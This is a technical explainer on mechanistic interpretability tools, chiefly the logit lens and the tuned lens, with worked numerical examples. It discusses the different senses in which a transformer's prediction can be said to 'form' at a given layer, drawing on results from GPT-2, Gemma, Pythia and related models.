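# The logit lens and CKA as tools for tracking where predictions form across transformer layers

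## What does it mean for a prediction to form at a layer?

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns each word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It computes these probabilities through layers that run one after another. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers, and GPT-3 has 96. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how such models compute their outputs, often ask at which layer a given answer appears, and they tend to report the finding in the form "the prediction forms at layer 24".

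The logit lens converts one hidden state, the vector of numbers that the model holds for one piece of the text after a given layer, into words. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures, with a single number, how similarly two layers arrange many inputs. People use "forms" in at least four senses when they discuss where a prediction forms, and what either tool can show depends on which sense is meant. Telling these senses apart takes some knowledge of how the model gets from text to a prediction.

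### From text to probabilities

A tokenizer splits the prompt "The capital of France is" into tokens, the units that the model works with. This prompt normally becomes five tokens, one per word. Common words are usually single tokens, while rarer ones are split into pieces. For example, Llama-3.1-70B uses four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). A leading space counts as part of a token, so "Paris" with a leading space and "Paris" without one are separate entries in the vocabulary, and only the version with the space fits after "is".

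An embedding table supplies a vector for each token. The first transformer, introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), used vectors of 512 numbers; Gemma-3-4B uses 2,560. The hidden states can be pictured as a grid with one column per token and one row per layer.

Each layer has two parts. For each position, the attention part computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, then adds up information from them in proportion to the weights. A mask excludes later positions, so the state at "is" can draw on all five tokens, but the state at "France" cannot depend on "is". The second part, the feed-forward block (or MLP), processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a learned matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by another matrix. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues,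 2026) describes a rough division of labour in which attention moves information between positions and feed-forward blocks transform it, often supplying recalled facts. The France prompt needs both. The model predicts the sixth word from the column for "is", so information about France has to move there, and at some point it has to be transformed into a prediction of "Paris".

Neither part replaces the vector it works on. Each computes a change and adds it:

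$$h^{(l+1)} = h^{(l)} + f(h^{(l)})$$

Here $h^{(l)}$ is the hidden state after $l$ layers, and $f$ is the function that the next layer's attention and feed-forward block compute together. This function differs from layer to layer and, through attention, also depends on the states at earlier positions. Because each layer adds to the previous state, the last hidden state is the original embedding plus the contributions of all the layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Whatever a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it, and they saw hints that some components do this.

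The addition is also why all hidden states in a model have the same dimension. Vectors can only be added if they have the same number of entries, so $f(h^{(l)})$ and the sum must both have as many entries as $h^{(l)}$. Vaswani and colleagues fixed one width for the embeddings and every sub-layer for this reason. Because the width is shared, a state from a middle layer can be fed into components built for the final layer. The result may not make sense, though, because a direction that represents "Paris" at layer 30 may not represent it at layer 10.

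After the last layer, a final normalisation rescales the vector. The model then multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

$$z = W_U \,\mathrm{norm}(h^{(L)})$$

The entries of $z$ are the logits, one score per token. Training fits $W_U$ to vectors that have gone through the normalisation, which is why, as *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) explains, researchers who decode an intermediate state apply the normalisation to it first. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

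$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If "Paris" had a logit of 12, "Lyon" 9 and "the" 8, and there were no other tokens, "Paris" would get about 94% of the probability, "Lyon" about 5% and "the" under 2%.

The model runs this last step in every column, so it also predicts what follows "The capital" and "The capital of". Only the column for "is" matters here. To generate more than one token, the model appends the new token to the prompt and runs again.

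### Four meanings of "forms at layer l"

The weakest of the four claims is that someone can already read the answer from the hidden state at layer $l$. How early this is possible depends a good deal on the method used to read it. In *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Ma and Wolfinger (2026) ran the France prompt through Phi-2, a model with 32 layers. With the logit lens, "Paris" first appeared at around layer 24 or 25. It appeared from layer 6 onwards with Patchscopes, a method that inserts the hidden state into a second run of a model, using a prompt designed to make the model put that state into words.

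A gap of some eighteen layers is hard to attribute to Phi-2 alone. A state inserted into a second run passes through more layers there, and those layers may compute Paris from France. Barez and colleagues raise the same worry about probes, which are classifiers trained to detect a property in hidden states. A flexible enough probe may compute the property instead of finding it. An answer can thus count as readable at a layer before the original run has produced it. A readable answer is also not necessarily the one the model would give if it had to stop at that layer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) makes this point about the steps of a model's written reasoning, where a probe's early success does not show that the model's own output favours the answer at that step.

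A stricter claim is that the top guess has settled, meaning that it equals the final prediction at layer $l$ and at every layer after it. The first layer for which this holds is the saturation layer. Northeastern University's *Week 1*, a set of course notes on interpretability, gives an example with the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", where the decoded guess goes from "thing" through "jazz" and "horn" (twice) to "trumpet". The guess is close in meaning to the answer well before the end, but it settles only at the last step. Lincroft and colleagues also warn that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highest at layer 10. The saturation layer can therefore be identified only after running all the layers. It also shows only when the top token stops changing, and that token's probability may keep rising or falling long after that layer.

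Both of these claims concern what an observer sees in the hidden state. To find out whether later layers use it, researchers have to intervene in the model. In activation patching, they replace a hidden state in one run with the corresponding state from another and see whether the output changes. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) did this in Gemma-3-4B with prompts that name a country and call for its capital. They replaced the hidden state at "Russia" with the state at "Japan" from an otherwise identical prompt. When they made the swap at layer 21 or earlier, the model answered "Tokyo". From layer 22 on, it answered "Moscow", because the later columns already contained the information about the country and changing the country's own column no longer affected the answer.

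The same study also found that a readable word can apparently have little effect on the answer. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Gemma-3-4B answers "Austin", and on questions of this type the state's name is typically readable in the last column from layer 23 or 25, depending on the lens. Swapping "Texas" for "California" in the Dallas column at layer 21 produced the new state's capital in 92% of the pairs tested, while the same kind of swap in the last column did so in at most 8%. However, the swap altered only the component of the hidden state that decodes as the word. Replacing the whole hidden state in the last column did change the answer from layer 25 on, so that column matters, though seemingly not because of its "Texas" component.

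Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, report a wider gap in Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. They had the model play both sides of research-planning conversations between people of differing expertise, and trained probes to tell which of four levels the partner had. The probes did best at layer 8, with 79% accuracy against 25% for guessing. They then added the difference between the states for two levels of partner to the residual stream. At layer 8 this moved the output of a last-layer probe about 1% of the way from one level to the other; at layer 36 the corresponding edit moved it 86% of the way. Probes for the partner's expertise do little better than chance in the upper half of this network, so much of the evidence comes from a second check, in which late edits changed about a third of the five most likely next tokens and edits at layer 8 changed almost none. The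 study covers one model and 28 synthetic conversations, and a partner's expertise is an attribute of the input rather than a next-word prediction.

A much smaller system shows the same split more clearly. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes a model trained to match nested brackets, in which probes recover the nesting depth, the distance to the matching bracket, and which bracket is currently open. Erasing the directions for depth and distance barely affected performance, but blocking the attention link that carries the open bracket ruined it.

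The last meaning is that layer $l$ performs the computation that produces the answer. This is a claim about what the layer adds, $f(h^{(l)})$, rather than about the state. Because the residual stream accumulates, the state at layer 25 contains the contributions of all the layers below. Showing that this state matters therefore doesn't show which of those layers computed the answer.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, looked for the layer where GPT-2 Medium produces the names of capital cities. Their prompt gave the capital of France as an example and then asked for the capital of Poland. At the last token position, the top decoded word at layer 18 was "Poland". It changed to "Warsaw" when the feed-forward block of layer 19 added its output, and stayed the same through the final layer. They then added that block's output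 vector to the model's activations on unrelated text, a string of random words in which "China" kept recurring, and the model's top word changed from "China" to "Beijing".

That is better evidence than the decoded words alone, since the vector could produce the right capital in a text with no hint that capitals were wanted. It doesn't show that the computation happens in a single layer, however. The researchers had to overwrite several feed-forward blocks at once, in layers 18 to 23, and across countries the right capital became the top prediction in only 21% of cases. They suspect the model normally spreads the update over several layers.

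### One prompt, four layers

In the Poland example, the answer becomes readable and settles at layer 19, and the block that seems to produce it is also in that layer. When the layers coincide like this, saying that the prediction "forms at layer 19" is unlikely to mislead. The layers can also differ, as the France prompt can illustrate.

Suppose a 32-layer model is given the prompt "The capital of France is". In the column for "France", the feed-forward block of layer 15 adds the information that this country's capital is Paris. At layer 20, attention copies that information into the column for "is". Up to layer 19, a researcher can change the answer to "Tokyo" by replacing the state at "France" with the state at "Japan" from a matching prompt. From layer 20, the replacement has no effect because the answer depends on the state at "is". At first, the copied information lies in directions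 that have little effect on the unembedding matrix's output, so the logit lens shows nothing informative in the last column until layer 24, where "Paris" ranks first. At layers 26 and 27, "a" ranks above "Paris", since "The capital of France is a" can also begin a sentence. "Paris" ranks first again from layer 28 onward.

| What "forms" means | Layer in the imagined model |
|---|---|
| The computation that produces "Paris" happens there | 15 |
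| Later layers use the information in the last column | 20 |
| The logit lens reads "Paris" in the last column | 24 |
| The top guess no longer changes | 28 |

The order of the rows can differ. A readout method as powerful as Patchscopes might give "Paris" at layer 6 of this model too, before the layer that computes it.

Which layer matters depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to save computing time by stopping the model early, known as early exit, should wait for layer 28, because stopping at layer 26 would print "a". Someone who edits the state at "France" to make the model answer as though the question were about Japan has to do so before layer 20, at a depth where the logit lens shows no sign of "Paris" in the last column.

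## How does the logit lens read a prediction from an intermediate layer?

A transformer normally applies its final normalisation and unembedding matrix only to the hidden state after the last layer. The logit lens also applies them to the states after earlier layers, which gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every depth. The method involves no training. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), a study of transformers that run the same layers several times, points out that if the lens produces an answer from a hidden state, that state already lines up with the directions the model uses for its output.

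### The procedure

To apply the lens at one position, usually the last token of the prompt, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Run the prompt through the whole model and save the hidden state after each layer.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation to one of the saved states.
3. Multiply the result by the unembedding matrix, which gives one logit per token.
4. Turn the logits into probabilities with softmax, then go back to step 2 for the next layer.

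In symbols, the distribution at layer $l$ is

$$p^{(l)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h^{(l)})\big)$$

At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's ordinary output, so the sequence of distributions across layers, called the prediction trajectory, always ends at the real prediction. Researchers usually draw it as a heatmap with layers along one side and token positions along the other. In the convention Lincroft and colleagues describe, each cell shows the most probable token and one number, such as its probability.

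Each cell holds a token, which may be only part of a word. In a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues ran, a philosophy student gave Llama-3.1-8B a list of male and female pairs ending in "actor: actress, pilot:". "Steward" ranked highly in several middle layers, but the top token in the last layer was "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

Step 2 matters because the unembedding matrix is meant for vectors of a certain size. GPT-2 normalises vectors with LayerNorm, which Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* breaks into four operations: subtracting the mean of the vector's entries, dividing by their standard deviation, multiplying each entry by a learned weight and adding a learned constant to each. A common alternative, RMSNorm, doesn't subtract the mean.

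The division sets the scale of the logits, which would otherwise grow in proportion to the length of the state. That length varies a good deal. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that the state at the first position in GPT-2 Medium grows from a length of about 500 to 3,600 in a single early layer. Without normalisation, a state seven times as long in the same direction would give far more extreme probabilities. Dividing by a single positive number cannot change which token ranks first, but the other three operations can, because they alter the vector's direction.

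Published versions of the lens differ in whether and how they normalise the state. Barez and colleagues write the formula without any normalisation. The first version, from 2020, normalised the state but left out the learned weights and constants. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies why language models miscount the letters in a word, decodes the residual stream at two points inside each layer and uses the normalisation that belongs to each point. These variants can produce different top tokens from the same state, so layer numbers from two papers are comparable only if both use the same variant.

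All versions of the logit lens compute the output the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing to the residual stream, as *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) notes. The lens therefore does not predict how those layers will change the state. This is an advantage for some purposes. That paper, for example, uses the lens to measure how close each state is to one from which the answer could be read directly.

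Zero can be an unnatural value for a component's output, though. Nanda warns that a component may act as a constant offset, with an output always between 100 and 102, for example, and that setting it to zero may then break the model. If the later layers add nearly the same vector whatever the text, the lens omits that vector and may give the wrong prediction even when the state already contains the answer.

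### A worked example

Suppose a model has three layers, two-dimensional hidden states, a three-token vocabulary and no normalisation. The rows of its unembedding matrix are (1, 0) for "Paris", (0, 1) for "the" and (−1, 0) for "banana". At the last position, the hidden states after layers 1, 2 and 3 are (0.2, 1.0), (1.1, 1.0) and (3, 1).

Each logit is the dot product of the state and the token's row, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The first state gives "Paris" a logit of 1 × 0.2 + 0 × 1.0 = 0.2, "the" 1.0 and "banana" −0.2. Softmax raises $e$ to each logit, which gives 1.22, 2.72 and 0.82, then divides each result by their sum, 4.76. "Paris" gets a probability of 0.26 and "the" gets 0.57, so the lens's prediction after layer 1 is "the".

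After layer 2 the logits are 1.1, 1.0 and −1.1. "Paris" has a probability of 0.50, just ahead of "the" at 0.45. After layer 3 the logits are 3, 1 and −3, and the probability of "Paris" rises to 0.88.

The top token thus changes at layer 2. No layer changes the second entry of the state, so "the" keeps a logit of 1.0 throughout. Its probability still falls from 0.57 to 0.12, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and "Paris" takes a growing share. In a real model, a token's probability may also fall while its logit stays the same, so a drop in probability alone is poor evidence that a layer suppressed the token.

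### Summarising a trajectory

For GPT-2, whose vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, each layer's distribution contains 50,257 probabilities, so researchers summarize it. The simplest summary is the top-1 token, the most probable token at each layer. It ignores all lower-ranked tokens, so many studies also track the rank of the final token, which is the position of the model's eventual prediction in each layer's ordering. Barez and colleagues illustrate the difference with a twelve-layer model given the input "A B C A B". The token "C" might enter the top 20 at layer 6 and reach first place only at the end, and the top-1 token would not show this rise in the layers between.

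KL divergence compares whole distributions. Measured against the final one, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(L)}\,\|\,p^{(l)}\big) = \sum_i p_i^{(L)} \ln \frac{p_i^{(L)}}{p_i^{(l)}}$$

It is zero when layer $l$ gives exactly the final distribution, and it is large when layer $l$ gives very little probability to tokens that the model ends up favouring. Entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, measures how widely a single distribution spreads its probability. With three tokens it runs from 0, for certainty, to about 1.10, for an even split. Since it makes no reference to the final prediction, a layer can have low entropy and a wrong answer. For the worked example, the summaries are:

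| After layer | Top-1 token | Probability of "Paris" | Rank of "Paris" | KL to final | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | 0.26 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 2 | Paris | 0.50 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| 3 | Paris | 0.88 | 1 | 0 | 0.38 |

The saturation layer is layer 2, since the top token no longer changes after it. The KL divergence first drops below 0.1 at layer 3, so a researcher using that threshold would choose layer 3 instead. Both answers describe the same trajectory correctly. At layer 2 the right token leads by five percentage points, and most of the model's final confidence develops in later layers.

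The KL divergence can also settle before the top token does. Suppose the final distribution gives "Paris" 51% and "the" 49%, and the layer before it gives the reverse. The KL divergence between the two distributions is below 0.001, so by that measure the prediction formed earlier, yet the top token changes in the last layer. Near-ties like this make the saturation layer late even when the distribution is barely changing.

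Real trajectories are also less smooth than the worked example. *transformer_lens.ActivationCache*, a documentation page for the interpretability library TransformerLens, applies the lens to an eight-layer model with the prompt "Why did the chicken cross the". Before the first layer, 4,442 tokens ranked above "road". After each successive layer, the number was 382, 982, 1,160, 408, 145, 78, 387 and 6. The rank of "road" worsened after the second and third layers, and again after the seventh. The model never ranks "road" first, so these counts track the correct answer and not the model's prediction. A saturation layer can be defined only for the prediction.

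Averaging over prompts adds another choice, because the average of each prompt's peak can differ from the peak of the averaged curve. Suppose the answer's probability peaks at 0.9 at layer 3 for one prompt and at layer 6 for another, and is 0.1 at every other layer. The average of the peaks is 0.9, but the averaged curve peaks at 0.5. *Beyond the Training Horizon* states that it uses the peak of the averaged curve.

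### The first results, on GPT-2

The logit lens comes from a 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*, by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. He ran the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and hidden states of 1,600 numbers, on part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper.

The decoded guesses tended to go from nonsense to words of the right grammatical type and then to better guesses, though some texts skipped a stage. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", a middle layer gave "oreceptor", and later layers changed this to the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the lens first gave "million", and the model's final output was a comma, where the paper has "billion". In most cases the final token ranked high by the middle of the network. The KL divergence to the final distribution also fell fairly smoothly, and often came close to zero well before the last layer. nostalgebraist concluded that the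 model forms a reasonable guess about halfway through and then refines it. The idea that networks with residual connections refine their answer step by step predates the lens. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traces it to papers from 2017 and 2018.

He was more surprised by how quickly the input token disappeared. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so decoding a state before the first layer returns the input token. After a single layer, the KL divergence to the final distribution had already dropped sharply, and the lens almost never showed the input token again. The decoded tokens did not shift gradually from input to output across the layers, as one might expect. He first took this to mean that the model discards its input at once and works with predictions from then on.

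Readers of the post objected to this inference, and he added a correction. KL divergence is not a distance, because it depends on which distribution comes first. In the worked example, the divergence between layers 1 and 3 is 0.89 in one direction and 1.33 in the other. KL divergence also violates the triangle inequality, so the direct divergence between two distributions can exceed the sum of the divergences through a third. A drop in KL towards the output is therefore weak evidence of how far the state has moved from the input. When he measured the divergence from the input instead, he still found a jump after the first layer, but it was much smaller. The input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000, much closer to the top than chance would put it.

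In an example about copying, the text first explained that people who mention plasma sometimes mean a state of matter. Its next sentence opened with "Other times, when people say", and the model correctly predicted "plasma" again. In the last column, though, "plasma" ranked low until the final few layers. The model must have kept the word somewhere to copy it, but the lens gave little sign of this at the position where the prediction appears. In the column for the first "plasma", the word's rank stayed high through the layers. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare words for later use, but noted that the pieces of "GPT" in the other passage were also unusual and the model had preserved them less well.

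These findings come from a handful of passages and one family of models, and the method works much less well on some other families. The post's author called it a "lens" because it extracts some of the information in the hidden states. He expected the hidden states to also hold information that a list of likely next tokens cannot express, and the plasma example supports this.

### Why a middle state can be decoded at all

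Training optimizes only the model's final output, so intermediate states don't have to be decodable with the unembedding matrix. nostalgebraist pointed out that another model could compute exactly the same function as GPT-2 and the logit lens could still fail on it. For example, each layer might first rotate the vector it receives. A rotation loses no information, and later layers could account for it, but the rotated vectors would no longer align with the unembedding matrix.

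In the worked example, rotating the second state by 90 degrees turns (1.1, 1.0) into (−1.0, 1.1). The lens would then give "the" 49%, "banana" 45% and "Paris" 6%. If layer 3 undid the rotation before adding its own output, the model would still predict "Paris" with 88% probability. Failing to find a word with the lens is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent.

He suggested two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't behave like this. One is the residual connection, which leaves the state unchanged when a layer adds nothing. To rotate the state, a layer would have to compute the exact difference between the old vector and the rotated one, and there is no obvious reason why training would lead to that.

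The other reason is weight decay, a common training technique that penalises weights in proportion to their squares. Because of the squaring, one big change incurs a larger penalty than several small ones that add up to it. If a layer uses a weight of 1 to make some change by itself, the penalty is 1. Four layers that each make a quarter of the change with a weight of 0.25 have a total penalty of 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25. Weight decay therefore pushes the model to spread a computation over many layers, so the state moves towards the output gradually.

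Together, these reasons would explain why the lens finds readable words and why the trajectory is fairly smooth. They are plausible arguments about tendencies in training, but the post doesn't test them, for instance by training a model without weight decay. The abrupt change after the first layer also doesn't follow from them, as nostalgebraist noted.

### Dividing the logit among the layers

The lens reads the running total in the residual stream. Because the total is a sum, a researcher can also decode each layer's contribution separately. Write $\Delta^{(l)}$ for what layer $l$ adds to the stream and $u_w$ for the row of the unembedding matrix that belongs to token $w$. Leaving normalisation aside, the final logit of $w$ is

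$$z_w = u_w \cdot h^{(0)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} u_w \cdot \Delta^{(l)}$$

where $h^{(0)}$ is the embedding. Each term is the amount by which one layer raises or lowers the token's logit directly. This technique is known as direct logit attribution. Each $\Delta^{(l)}$ divides further into an attention term and a feed-forward term, as in the version of the formula in *CoRect* (2026).

In the worked example, the state after layer 1 gives "Paris" a logit of 0.2, layer 2 adds 0.9 and layer 3 adds 1.9, for a total of 3.0. The top token changes at layer 2, but layer 3 contributes about twice as much. The layer where a word first becomes the top prediction may therefore not be the one that raises its logit most, and may have added only the small amount the word still needed to overtake the other tokens.

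Researchers often apply the technique to the difference between two logits, which equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities. A single logit is hard to interpret because only differences between logits affect the probabilities. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) give an example from GPT-2 Small in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*. After "A report about the Impressionists", the model assigns a probability of 2.2% to "has" and 0.1% to "have", a logit difference of 3.1. They divided the attention terms further, by the input token that each piece of information came from, and traced the preference for "has" mainly to "report", the singular noun that the verb has to agree with.

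LayerNorm complicates the sum because it divides by the standard deviation of the entire final state, which depends on all the contributions at once. Researchers usually record the standard deviation from the actual run and treat it as a constant. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) explains that this makes LayerNorm linear without changing its result, so the separate terms still add up to the true logit.

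They do not measure the effect of removing a layer's contribution. Removing it usually shortens the final state, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes this effect as a form of self-repair.

The worked example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the model applies RMSNorm without learned weights, which divides each state by the square root of the average of its squared entries. For the final state (3, 1), the divisor is 2.24, and the logit of "Paris" becomes 1.34.

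| Part of the final state | Contribution to "Paris", scale held fixed | Fall in the "Paris" logit if removed | Rise in the lens's "Paris" logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| State after layer 1 | 0.09 | −0.07 | – |
| Layer 2 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The contributions add up to 1.34, as they should, but removing layer 3 lowers the logit by only 0.30. The last column shows how much the lens reading changes from one layer to the next. These changes make layer 2 look more important than layer 3 because the lens rescales each state by its own length. They therefore can't replace direct logit attribution.

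Normalising each contribution separately would be worse, because it would give layers 2 and 3 the same score of 1.41 although one adds more than twice as much as the other. The TransformerLens documentation warns against applying a fresh LayerNorm to each part for this reason. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) prints a formula that, taken literally, normalises each contribution this way.

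The example exaggerates the problem because it has only two dimensions and three parts. In a real model, one attention head (one of several units that run side by side in a layer's attention part) has less influence on the overall length, but the error can still be considerable. Baroni and colleagues compared the two measures for every attention head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences of text. For the logit of the correct next token, the fixed-scale estimate differed from the effect of actually removing the head's output by 49% of the average effect. They then replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a constant and retrained the model briefly. The error in this version was zero, and it predicted text almost as well as the original. A control model that had the same extra training but kept its LayerNorm had an error of 58%, so the normalisation caused the error.

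*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) reports a more reassuring result. It compares lens-style scores for components of GPT-2 with their direct effects on the normalised output, and finds that the two are largely similar and differ mainly in magnitude. This is compatible with the 49% error, which also concerns magnitude. The comparison covers only one task, but it suggests that the technique is better at showing which components matter than at measuring how much they matter.

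Direct logit attribution also counts only what a layer adds to the column where the prediction appears. In the imagined model from the previous section, the feed-forward block of layer 15 identifies Paris as France's capital, but it does so in the column for "France", so it contributes nothing directly to the logits at "is". The method instead attributes the prediction to the attention part of layer 20, which copies the information across, or to whichever later layer turns it into a direction that the unembedding matrix maps to "Paris".

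## Why does the logit lens fail in some layers and models, and do fitted lenses repair it?

As described in the previous section, a rotation could make a state unreadable to the logit lens without removing any information. This was hypothetical for GPT-2, but in some other model families the lens returns nonsense, or the wrong kind of word, through much of the network.

To correct this, two later methods multiply the hidden state by a matrix before decoding it. Each method estimates its matrix from data, but for a different purpose, so the two can give different results for the same layer.

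### Models that the logit lens cannot read

In 2021 nostalgebraist tried the lens on GPT-Neo, a family of open models, and it extracted nothing useful. He then passed each state through the model's last layer before decoding it, which helped only partly. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) shows this extended version applied to GPT-Neo-2.7B, a 32-layer model, with part of the abstract of *Attention Is All You Need* as input. Nothing interpretable appears before layer 21. Taken at face value, this result would mean that the first two thirds of the model's layers do not work on predicting the next word.

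The logit lens fails differently on BLOOM and OPT-125M, two other open models. In more than half of their layers, the lens's top token is often the input token. After "The capital of France is", for example, the lens would keep showing "is", and a reader could mistake this trace of the input for a strange prediction.

The lens can also systematically favour some words, even when its guesses on single prompts look plausible. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias by averaging the lens's probability for each vocabulary token over many texts, doing the same for the model's final output, and computing the KL divergence between the two averages. The divergence was about 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By the same measure, the final outputs of two Pythia models, one 75 times the size of the other, differ by 0.0068 bits. Such a bias undermines interpreting a trajectory as a series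 of updates. If the lens always underrates "the" at layer 10, a later rise in its probability is not evidence that the model has learned something from this prompt.

The logit lens fails partly because it leaves out the later layers' average contribution, which may be large (the constant offset from the previous section). It also fails because a few entries of the hidden state, known as rogue dimensions, vary far more than the rest. When these entries are huge, the final normalisation can shrink all the others. Rogue dimensions are unevenly distributed across layers. In Pythia 12B, two of them appear at layer 4.

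The third cause is representational drift, a change between layers in the directions that encode the same information. Belrose and colleagues looked for drift by comparing layers' covariance matrices, which record how each pair of hidden-state entries varies together across texts. In Pythia 12B, the matrices were less alike the further apart the layers were, even with the two rogue dimensions excluded. The covariance matrix also often changed sharply at the final layer, the one the unembedding matrix is fitted to.

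This is indirect evidence, because a covariance matrix can change when a layer adds new information without moving the old information, and it can stay the same when the direction that represents "Paris" changes. A better test is to fit a decoder to each layer and check whether it also works at other layers.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues built such a decoder and named it the tuned lens. It applies an affine map, which is a matrix multiplication followed by the addition of a constant vector, and then decodes the result as the logit lens does:

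$$q^{(l)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_l h^{(l)} + b_l)\big)$$

The matrix $A_l$ can rotate, stretch and mix the entries of the state, which addresses drift. The bias vector $b_l$ stands in for the average contribution of the later layers. Each layer has its own $A_l$ and $b_l$, while the model and its unembedding matrix stay fixed. For hidden states of 2,560 numbers, as in Gemma-3-4B, one matrix has about 6.6 million entries.

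The three-layer example from the previous section shows what the matrix can do. Rotating the state after layer 2 turned (1.1, 1.0) into (−1.0, 1.1), and the logit lens then put "the" first. The matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

rotates it back to (1.1, 1.0), so "Paris" returns to first place with 50%.

In a real model nobody knows the right matrix in advance. Belrose and colleagues therefore trained each pair to minimise the average KL divergence between the final distribution and the lens's:

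$$\min_{A_l,\,b_l}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p^{(L)}\,\|\,q^{(l)})\big]$$

Each map in the tuned lens is trained to match the model's own output, including its mistakes. A probe trained on the true next word might learn facts that the model lacks, but this objective doesn't reward a map for learning them. Each map starts as the identity matrix, which makes the tuned lens identical to the logit lens, and trains for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each. Training a full set of maps took less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

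"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" tested models with up to 20 billion parameters and scored the lenses by perplexity, which measures how poorly a distribution predicts the actual next token. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to an even choice among 20 tokens. The tuned lens consistently had much lower perplexity and much less bias than the logit lens. It also produced readable predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

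The fitted maps can be used to test for drift. A map trained for one layer of Pythia 12B usually worked on neighbouring layers with only a modest loss. The loss grew as the layers' covariance matrices became less alike, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between loss and similarity. The directions change much less with fine-tuning than with depth. Maps trained on LLaMA 13B worked almost as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from it, as Vicuna's own maps did. At worst, the LLaMA maps added 0.3 bits per byte to the divergence from the final output.

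Low perplexity alone does not show that the lens relies on anything the model uses. To check, Belrose and colleagues searched for the direction in the hidden state whose removal changed the lens's output most, then for the next most important direction at right angles to it, and so on. They removed a direction by setting the component along it to its average over the dataset, and then did the same inside the running model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model.

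A second experiment tested whether the lens's output and the model's final output changed in the same way. In Pythia 160M, the researchers replaced the components along the ten most important directions with those from another text, then compared the resulting shifts in the lens's distribution and the final distribution. The shifts agreed more closely in later layers, and at every layer they agreed somewhat more closely for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

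These checks make it unlikely that the tuned lens relies on irrelevant features, but they don't show how far the model's computation has progressed at a given layer. For example, a direction that represents "France" would strongly affect both the lens's prediction and the model's, even at a layer before the model has computed "Paris".

### How far the apparent onset moves

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) ran both lenses on GPT-2 Small over 204,800 tokens of encyclopedia text. He numbers the model's 12 layers from 0 to 11. Each score is the share of positions where the lens's top token is the one that actually comes next.

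| After layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding only | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| 4 | 5.9% | 12.6% |
| 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| 7 | 17.0% | 24.6% |
| 8 | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| 10 | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| 11 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

At layer 4, the tuned lens is right more than twice as often as the logit lens from the same hidden states. If the onset of a prediction is defined as the first layer with 10% accuracy, it falls at layer 6 with the logit lens and layer 2 with the tuned lens. If it is defined as the first layer with half of the final accuracy, it falls at layers 8 and 7. The choice of lens therefore matters much more for claims about when a prediction first appears than for claims about when most of it has formed.

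Balogh also recorded the layer at which the tuned lens first predicts the correct word. The lens does so at some layer for 47% of tokens, but the final layer is right for only 39%, so for roughly 8% of tokens the correct word ranks first at an earlier layer but not at the final one.

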